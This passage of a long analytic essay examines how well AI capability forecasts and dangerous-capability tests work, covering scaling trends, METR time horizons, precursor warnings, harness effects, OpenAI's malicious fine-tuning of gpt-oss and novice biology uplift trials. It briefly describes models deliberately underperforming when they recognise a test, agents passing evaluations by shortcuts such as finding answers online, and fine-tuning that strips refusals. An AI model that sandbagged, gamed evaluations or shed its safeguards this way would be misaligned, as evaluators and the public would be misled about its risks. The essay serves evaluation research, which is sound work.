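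Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. They found that the loss on six of their tasks improved while scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise. They also thought the lack of partial credit did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared in tasks where a model only picks from a list. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's evidence on multiple-choice scoring partly addresses this objection. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported cases were products of the analysis, not that abilities never emerge suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

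The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) raised a different objection in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* They argue that no result could refute the claim that larger models will gain unexpected new abilities, because it names no ability and no date. The claim that loss will keep falling along a fitted curve, by contrast, would be refuted if the loss stopped falling. They are right about the general claim, but a forecaster can avoid the problem by naming the benchmark, the score and the date.

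### A task with ten steps

The argument about scoring rests on arithmetic. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, so it completes the whole task with probability *p*¹⁰. If *p* is 80 percent, the model completes the task about 11 percent of the time. If *p* is 95 percent, it completes the task about 60 percent of the time. A modest improvement in each step therefore turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

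At 50 percent per step, the model would finish only about one task in a thousand. It would probably score zero on a test of 100 tasks, and so would a model that gets one step in ten right, although the first model is much closer to success. Testers who mark each step can see the difference and have a better chance of predicting when models will start finishing tasks.

This explains how steady progress on individual steps can produce a sudden rise in completed tasks. It doesn't predict how fast the model will improve at each step, and it assumes the model can already do each one some of the time. If the model can never do one of the ten steps, it will never finish the task, however good it becomes at the other nine. Grading each step separately would show which one the model can't do, but not when a model would learn it.

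The steps are not independent in practice either. A model can notice and correct a mistake. If it corrected half of its errors, a success rate of 80 percent per step would become 90 percent, and it would finish 35 percent of tasks instead of 11. Uncorrected mistakes can make later ones more likely, according to research cited in *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026).

Calling the jump a mirage can also mislead people about the danger, because someone who gets nine of the ten steps in making a weapon right does not have a weapon. Partial credit is better for forecasting, but the all-or-nothing score better reflects whether the harm can happen.

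### How often small models predict larger ones

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) counted how often performance on individual tasks follows a simple curve. They used 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had trained many small models on different collections of text. They considered a task predictable if its score changed in a straight line with a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, met this definition. On the other 28, performance worsened as models grew, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy or flat to show a clear trend.

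The same task could also look predictable in one study and unpredictable in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and one by Magnusson and colleagues. On a test of common-sense questions, performance went up and down with scale in Gadre's study but improved along a clean curve in Magnusson's. Gadre's team had offered fewer answer choices, among other differences in method. On a reading test called BoolQ, Magnusson's models showed no trend, but they covered only a narrow range of losses. Gadre's models covered a wider range and did show a trend.

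The BoolQ result suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks might also look regular with more or better data. But a curve that fits existing models well may not continue, so the 39 percent figure doesn't measure how often forecasts come true. It does show that forecasters need to establish the trend for each task, using the same testing method throughout, before relying on it.

Other results are more encouraging for less specific questions. Gadre's team found clearer trends when they averaged over dozens of tasks, probably because irregularities in single tasks partly cancel out. Magnusson's team used small models to predict only which of two collections of training text would produce the better large model, and the predictions were right about 80 percent of the time. These findings help a developer choose training data, but they are much less useful for predicting a dangerous capability,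 which may depend on one or two particular skills that the average might not include.

How far apart the models are in scale also matters. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) proposed a formula that predicts scores from the computing power used in training and the amount of text the model receives with each question. The paper reported accurate predictions for two models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. But the larger model has less than twice as many parameters as the smaller, so this result is weak evidence about predictions across the factor of a thousand that OpenAI attempted.

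### Forecasting agents

A three-week project requires an agent, a model that works by itself with tools over many steps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting the best models' scores. Each started from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from that. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, and used it to predict the score.

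The researchers compared the methods by using earlier models to predict the scores of later ones, which were already known. They put 38 models in order of release and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and finally fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth. The benchmarks consisted of questions and instructions and did not require agents. The best method used a model's release date to predict a summary of its scores on other benchmarks, then used that summary to predict the target score. Its typical error was about 8 percentage points. The error was about 9.5 points when the method used people's preferences instead of the summary, and about 12 points when the score was predicted directly from computing power.

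The best forecasting methods may have used a model's release date because it reflects improvements in both training methods and computing power. The date doesn't itself make a model better, so it is a good guide only while those improvements continue at about the same pace. Some of the periods in the exercise were as short as two months, so the exercise gives little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

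Pimpale and colleagues then predicted that in January 2026 the best agents would solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and agents with a simple harness would solve 54 percent. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for its model Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best results by the forecast date. With a very simple harness, the same model solved about 74 percent. The forecast was therefore about 6 points too high for the best agents and about 20 points too low for those with a simple harness.

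They had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because the forecasts left out the effect of letting models do much more computing while answering. Models that reason at length before acting probably need less help from an elaborate harness. A trend fitted mostly to older models could not include that change.

Another problem with the higher forecast was that its fitted curve assumed a score of 100 percent was attainable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. Because of these tests, a forecaster could have predicted the models' programming ability perfectly and still got the score wrong.

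One forecast had agents matching human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A company deciding whether to add safeguards next year would learn little from a range of nearly eight years.

Some researchers hope to avoid running long tests on agents. *PACE* (2026) argues that cheaper tests can in principle predict an agent's score, because both measure skills such as planning and writing code. This could save a lot of money when testing a model that already exists. Next year's model can't take even the cheaper tests yet, so someone would still have to predict its scores on them.

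### Precursor capabilities and the warning gap

Developers who can't predict when a dangerous capability will arrive can test regularly for a precursor capability, an easier one that should arrive first. If a model shows the precursor, they stop or add safeguards. If it doesn't, they assume they can train somewhat further without reaching the dangerous capability.

Under its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It wanted warning signs to appear at no more than one-sixth of the effective computing power at which the danger would begin. In the worst case, a warning sign would appear just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, at four times the effective computing power. The dangerous level would then be only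 1.5 times the amount already used.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that nobody can justify relying on such a gap, because a model may not need the precursor. They accept that some abilities probably come in a predictable order. For example, a model seems likely to learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden way in. But developers have no general method for proving the order.

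Even if a precursor ability appears before the dangerous one, the gap between them may be too short to give developers a warning. Suppose the dangerous task takes ten steps and the precursor takes three steps of the same difficulty. A model that gets 60 percent of steps right completes the precursor about 22 percent of the time and the dangerous task less than 1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, it completes the precursor 51 percent of the time and the dangerous task 11 percent. Developers who test both models get a clear warning. But if the next model goes from 60 percent to 95 percent per step, success rises to 86 percent on the precursor and 60 percent on the dangerous task, and developers learn about both abilities at once.

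Models can also gain the precursor ability and the dangerous one at the same time if a single weakness was holding back both. For example, if models fail at both tasks because they lose track of long instructions, fixing that fault could let them succeed at both. Better elicitation could have the same effect on an existing model, and developers would then have no new training run as a cue to test again.

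The harm from a missed warning depends on the threat. If the worry is misuse, a company can still test the finished model before releasing it, and withhold it if necessary. If the worry is that a model will act on its own, Barnett and Thiergart point out that the danger could begin during training or while the company uses the model internally. A test after training might come too late.

Developers could earn more trust by showing that precursors had given enough warning in the past. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart saw no such record, and they thought there might not be many generations of models before a dangerous one. A short record would prove little, because by the formula used for the O-ring trials, five successful warnings in a row would still leave open a failure rate of up to 45 percent, even if the next case resembled the earlier ones.

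Precursors are still worth testing for, because finding one gives developers a reason to prepare, even if the dangerous capability doesn't strictly require it. Barnett and Thiergart's objections apply mainly to treating the absence of a precursor as permission to continue.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has tried to measure general progress on one scale. Its staff time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A horizon of two hours means the model would succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

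METR's original 2025 study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found a similar doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) to 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

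One possible explanation for such steady growth is that errors compound over the steps of a task. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, and one that gets 99.5 percent right has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, so if error rates halved at regular intervals, task length would double at regular intervals too. *When Is Smaller Greener?* cites a 2026 study by Mittal in which a single success rate per step described well how agents' success fell as tasks grew longer. That rate was higher for larger models but stayed below 100 percent even for the strongest.

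By May 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too short to measure the models. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the length at which it would fail half the time is beyond any task in the set, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR also cautioned that its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. Longer tasks would help, but timing a skilled person on each one would take days or weeks.

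The trend still gives a rough prediction about the three-week project, which is about 120 hours of work. Starting from 16 hours, a model's horizon would have to double 2.9 times, which would take under nine months at the faster rate and about 19 months at the slower one. The faster rate fits recent models better, but the slower one is based on a longer record, and METR's measurements can't show which will hold beyond 16 hours.

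Whichever rate is right, the prediction would be that models succeed about half the time on tasks like METR's, which have clear goals and results that are easy to score. A research project may also require someone to decide partway through that the original question was a bad one. The forecaster therefore has to extrapolate both from today's models to next year's and from METR's tasks to the research project.

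### The record of forecasts

Forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score a year later on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected about 13 percent, but a Google model reached 50 percent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with strong forecasting records when AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the forecasters' was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

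The institute's 2026 surveys do not settle the same question for broader abilities. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a median date of 2050 among experts for artificial general intelligence, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The definition required a system to outperform nearly all professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. No one can yet tell whether that forecast is right, but the institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

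Other forecasts have overestimated AI, especially its practical use. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists a decade later. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but a radiologist's job includes other work, and a hospital needs more than a good average score before it can rely on a machine.

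In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) suggests that extrapolating a trend often works for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and fails for tasks it can't do at all. In 2012 Hanson, who later used similar reasoning about Drexler's factories, asked AI experts how far their fields had come in 20 years and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of important AI abilities did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions, which were among the most prominent within nine years. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast also fits Erdil's rule, since it covered only problems that small models could sometimes solve.

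For tasks beyond current models, Erdil would start from the human brain, which shows that such tasks are possible with a certain amount of computing. By his estimates, developers already have enough computing power and data for most tasks but lack a learning method as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take between the computing used in AI so far, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and the 10⁴⁵ he gives as a limit for evolution, and he treats every factor of ten in that range as equally likely. If developers use a thousand times more computing by 2030, they cover three of the 15 factors of ten, which gives a 20 percent chance of finding the method by then. He halves this to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing.

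The main advantage of this calculation over a trend is that it doesn't assume future AI will resemble today's. But its answer depends on the range he chose. If the search needed at most 10³⁵ operations, the same reasoning would give 60 percent before any discount. No test of a current model can show which range is right.

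## What a failed test shows

Forecasts of next year's model start from what this year's model can do, and a company that calls a model safe because it failed a test relies on knowing what the model can't do. But a failed test doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the ability. The model may instead have refused the request, misread the instructions or lost track of its earlier work. To tell these cases from a lack of ability, testers need some idea of what it means for a model to be able to do something.

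### What "can" means for a model

Philosophers have long asked what it means for a person to be able to do something. A pianist can play the piano even while she is asleep, so being able to play isn't the same as playing. One old answer is that a person can do something when she would succeed if she tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt this answer to AI. They argue that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

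In this sense, a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at that task. This doesn't assume that models have intentions. Testers can check it by changing the request. Suppose a tester asks a model "What is 23 + 34?" and it answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when "What is" becomes "What is the sum of". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would also get the original sum right, but it would still answer 57 after the numbers changed. A model that answers 58 to the original sum and 59 to the new one is probably trying to add and doing it badly.

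Success also depends on conditions such as the wording of the prompt and the tools available. Harding and Sharadin count a model as capable if it reliably succeeds, when it tries, under at least one set of conditions. A failure is therefore evidence of inability only if the model tried and the conditions suited it.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. It scored zero because it refused to answer them. After further training that rewarded it for complying and improved its performance in biology, it scored above the baseline for human experts. Some of that gain came from the biology training, but the original zero measured only the model's refusals.

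The definition is hard to apply to a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try. The model might still succeed if it tried, although many people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and suggest a repair. For someone worried about misuse, it matters more in practice whether an attacker could undo the training. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities, so the refusals were a removable safeguard. A model could also recognise that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, which testers could mistake for a lack of ability.

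### Why tests give lower bounds

Harding and Sharadin count a model as unable to do a task only if it would fail under every set of conditions, and testers can try only a few. Barnett and Thiergart argue on similar grounds that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but never upper bounds. After any failure, the model might still succeed with more training, better tools or a new way of prompting.

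In 2024, a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2 included programs with buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for its data. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of these flaws in the original tests. Security researchers at Google then built a new harness, Project Naptime, which gave the model tools that human researchers use, such as a debugger for watching a program as it runs. With this harness, the same model exploited 71 percent of the flaws on a single attempt and 100 percent when it could try several times.

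A model may also learn a missing skill during the task, from examples or instructions in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might look safe but be able to learn the missing skills this way.

They conclude that failure to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That is true of GPT-4 Turbo's first result, but it is too strong as a general rule. As in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, the strength of the evidence depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. A capable model was quite likely to fail the original test, since most human experts would do badly at exploiting a program they couldn't run or inspect. Failure is much better evidence when the model has had the tools an expert would use, plenty of time and several differently designed harnesses, and has still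 made no progress.

Testers can look for signs that the set-up is at fault. METR (2024) advised checking that a new model is not noticeably worse than earlier ones at basic skills, such as following instructions and using its tools in the right format. If it is, the testers probably need to fix something before they interpret its score. METR also advised testers with several versions of a model or harness to use the one that performs best.

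### Two scores for one model

By 2026, developers had known about harness effects for years, but the choice of harness could still change a result greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, 2026, reported that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with another called the Provider Adapter.

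The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. The Standard harness lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning effort. Extra reasoning therefore didn't make up for the difference in memory.

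OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July, when it was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels when it ran in a harness that retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations. Someone who had seen only the leaderboard could reasonably have concluded that no existing model could play the game.

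People then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted making this mistake in its own coverage. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models because it gives every model the same help. Harding and Sharadin would object that the same conditions can hold back one model more than another, and that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best. Their view seems right if the question is what Astra can do, because keeping a record of earlier reasoning is useful in any long task and doesn't solve the puzzles for the model. But a harness built for one benchmark could solve part of the puzzles itself, and Harding and Sharadin accept that a sufficiently complex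 harness in effect creates a new model. Whether the capability comes from the model or the harness matters less for a safety decision, because an attacker will use whatever combination works.

### Upper bounds for a stated effort

Testers can defend an upper bound on a model's capabilities if they specify whose efforts it covers. They may be able to show that someone with a certain budget, skills and access would fail to get the model to do a task, even though they can't show that nobody will ever succeed. Barnett and Thiergart accept this kind of bound in principle for misuse. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a model's general capabilities from what it can do in a particular deployment. Someone who reaches a model through a website can change the prompt but not the model's parameters, so testers can hold the parameters fixed too.

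Testers can state the effort they made by reporting a model's score at several levels of spending. METR (2026) treats a score as a function of the money, tokens or time spent, and compares a model's curve with a human's. Suppose a model scores 20 percent when testers spend $10 per task, 35 percent at $100 and 36 percent at $1,000. Spending more in the same way probably won't raise the score much. If the score had instead kept rising, to 50 percent at $1,000, the test would provide little basis for an upper bound on the score at $10,000.

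Spending alone is a poor measure of effort. Astra's run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000, while its run with the Provider Adapter did much better and cost about $19,000. If the curve of performance against spending is flat, spending more on the same harness is unlikely to help, but a new harness may have a quite different curve. Testers who claim an upper bound for a given budget therefore have to show that they spent it about as well as an attacker would.

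### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI tried to estimate such a bound before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Anyone can download its parameters and train it further, and the company can't take it back. A test of the released version would have missed capabilities that attackers might add, so Wallace and colleagues trained the model as an attacker might. They called this method malicious fine-tuning.

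They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and perhaps several million dollars for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They used the training methods OpenAI considered its most effective. For biology, they taught the model to use a web browser and trained it on specialist datasets. Because the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

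OpenAI had already judged o3 below its High threshold in both fields, so the researchers used it for comparison. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On a separate set of tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. The retrained model was still worse than the human experts at finding errors in procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

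The cybersecurity training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. In simulated networks, which required a long series of steps, gpt-oss and o3 both failed every task unless they received hints. The researchers also tried three other methods of drawing out the ability, and none added more than four percentage points. Most of the failures were general, such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands. That explains why more training on hacking didn't help, but it also means the model could raise its hacking score by getting better at long tasks in general, without learning anything more about hacking.

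The study was much more informative than a test of the released model would have been, and the researchers acknowledged most of its limitations. Their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple harnesses, although other researchers had got better results by dividing work among several agents. They had also filtered some biology out of the model's original training data, and an attacker might gain by putting it back.

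OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine the method while the study was under way. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. Some improved the evidence. METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in procedures, and OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overstated models' ability. METR also asked how many failures were refusals, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of its seven recommendations for eliciting more from the model but only two of its six for additional tests.

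METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. ProtocolQA mattered a great deal because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had scored below the experts. OpenAI said it had set its biology and chemistry thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders could therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the High threshold.

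The review had limits. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its published account. METR said it made one material edit at OpenAI's request but didn't change its conclusions.

The study's bound applies to the attacker Wallace and colleagues described, using the methods of 2025. METR noted that the study did not cover better-resourced actors. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for honest purposes and publish the result, which attackers could then use without paying for the training. The bound can also become outdated. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5 to 71 percent without any change to its parameters, and people will keep inventing harnesses and training methods for gpt-oss as long as copies of it exist.

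### None in ten

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated from their results that gpt-oss would solve 75 percent of the professional hacking challenges if it had 367 tries at each. They thought well-resourced attackers might manage that many tries while searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

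Tests of long tasks often include far fewer tries. By the formula used for the O-ring trials, ten failures out of ten are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With more tries, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries. If an attacker will make 100 tries, their overall chance of success stays below 5 percent only if each try has less than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding. To show this, testers would need nearly 6,000 runs without a success, almost 60 times as many tries as the attacker makes. That is impractical if each run takes a model several days.

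In 2024, Phuong and her colleagues proposed a method that needs fewer runs. They divided a task into stages, called milestones, and started the model at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones. Multiplying the success rates for the stages gives an estimate for the whole task. If a model succeeds at each of four stages one time in ten, it should complete the task about once in 10,000 tries. Testers can estimate that rate from a few dozen runs per stage instead of tens of thousands of full attempts.

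The method makes even complete failure look informative. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a four-milestone task from that study. Two of Google's Gemini models each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone, and Phuong and her colleagues reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task. Forty failures at the whole task would have been consistent with a success rate as high as about 7 percent. They got a much lower bound by assuming that the model must pass all four milestones and multiplying four small probabilities.

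Part of the bound also comes from the starting assumptions. Before the test, Phuong and her colleagues treated every success rate at each stage as equally likely, independently of the other stages. The expected success rate is then one half per stage, or one in 16 for the whole four-stage task. If they had divided the task into eight stages, the expected rate would have been one in 256 before the model had run. As *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes, a bound of this kind doesn't guarantee how often the method will be wrong, and the original study made no claim about an attacker who keeps trying.

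### Checking the estimates against real success rates

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times separately, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they counted a full run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order, the method worked well, and the true success rate fell outside the estimated range for only one task.

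When Højmark and colleagues counted any run that reached the right final answer, as an attacker would, the true rate fell outside the range for seven of the ten tasks. The method consistently underestimated the rate because models sometimes reached the answer by skipping milestones or taking them in a different order. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks in which each step depends on the one before. They expected larger errors in work that people can do in many different orders, such as fixing a big program.

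They also checked a method that Phuong and her colleagues had used when a model couldn't pass the milestones. The model proposes several next steps, and the testers rank them by the probability the model gives each one, with the most probable first. A human expert then picks the first step that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the *i*th step, the testers multiply the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), because they count a choice further down the list as more help from the expert.

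This factor is one half even when the expert takes the model's first suggestion. If a task has ten steps and the first suggestion is right every time, the formula gives the model about one chance in 1,000 of finishing alone, even though it may have needed no help. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were consistently too low and had little relation to the true success rates. The method can still show what a model could do with an expert's guidance, which matters if the attacker is an expert.

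An estimate that is too low is the more dangerous error here, because it can make a capable model look safe. Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing better methods from other sciences for estimating rare events, including methods that follow many partly successful attempts and copy the promising ones. These would let a model find its own route, but testers would still need a way to recognise progress.

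A prepared starting point may also differ from anything the model would produce itself, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* lists this among the assumptions behind its calculation. A model that starts from an expert's tidy code may do better than it would with its own muddled version, or worse because it doesn't know why the expert wrote the code that way. Even if the starting points are realistic, the milestones describe only one route. An accurate estimate for that route is a lower bound on the model's chance of completing the task by any route, so one in 2,700 can be an upper bound for the whole task only if no other route exists.

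## What a passed test shows

A pass shows that a model could complete the task with the tools and prompts the testers gave it. It therefore raises fewer doubts about the set-up than a failure does, and the main question becomes what the task represents. Suppose a model completes a practice research project written by testers, and its developer announces that the model can do three weeks of a scientist's work. The pass supports that claim only if the project required research skills and the model can also apply those skills to other projects, where nobody has cleaned the data or set the goal beforehand.

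A test has construct validity if it measures what people claim it measures. A result has external validity if it also holds outside the test. Pinch's question about how similar a test is to the actual use mostly concerns external validity, but even a test that closely resembles the use can measure the wrong thing.

### What the score measures

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, separates what people can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. An arithmetic test can show that a model would work as a calculator, but it shows very little about the model's intelligence. The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning.

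Claims about dangerous capabilities are usually concrete enough to test in principle. People could observe whether a novice can make a weapon with a model's help, if anyone were allowed to try. The weak point is normally the inference from success at a safe task to success at the dangerous one.

An agent can pass even a concrete task without having the ability the task is meant to test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents passed by taking a shortcut. Some agents found the hidden text of a capture-the-flag challenge on a blog. Others, asked to fix a bug, looked through the project's files for a later version in which a programmer had already fixed it. Their scores are weak evidence that they could break into an unfamiliar system or repair a new bug.

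Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, would reject any test that a system can pass without the mechanism the claim is about. This is too strict for many safety decisions. A company worried about hacking must take a successful break-in seriously, however the model managed it. But the mechanism affects whether the result holds outside the test, because an agent that looked up the answer will fail where there is no answer to look up. Testers can often find out whether a system used a short cut by changing the task so that the short cut no longer works, just as they can change the numbers in a sum to check whether a model is adding.

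### Novices in the laboratory

In biology, researchers can compare models' test scores with a large trial of people doing the work. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent. If the test measures the help a novice needs, a novice with one of these models should do much better in a laboratory than one without.

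Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

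Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five with just the internet (6.6 percent) completed the tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed before the results were known had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

Nine successes are too few to show that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the share who finished from 6.6 to about 12 percent, their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Suppose someone thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely. A result that isn't statistically significant would occur 64 percent of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95 percent of the time if it had no effect. After such a result, she should still give the doubling a probability of about 40 percent. The AI group did slightly worse, which should lower her estimate a little further.

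Other measurements from the same trial point towards a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. They made this estimate after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

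Whether the trial is reassuring depends on how large an effect would matter. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers who find no significant difference run an equivalence test, in which they choose the smallest worrying effect beforehand and check whether the data exclude it. Hong's interval excludes a fivefold uplift, the paper's example of such an effect, but not a twofold one.

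A fivefold uplift in the laboratory need not mean five times the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a study in which forecasters associated such a result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker also needs materials, a place to work, and the will to carry out the attack.

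The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they could work only during the sessions, could not ask a person for technical help, and had only four hours of training in using AI. According to METR (2026), a reflection by one of the trial's researchers, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

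### Why good answers did not produce good laboratory work

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't convey. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which is consistent with people needing to see how the work is done.

A study of biology tasks done at a computer also supports this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were from roughly the same period as those in the laboratory trial. The gap between the two uplifts is large, though one can't be subtracted from the other because accuracy on questions and completion of laboratory tasks are different measures.

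Users also missed out on some of the models' ability. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices working with them. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, about half of what the latest models score alone, though part of that gap may be because the novices used older models. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study test people alone, the model alone, and the two together, because a developer who tests only the model can't tell how much of its knowledge a user will gain.

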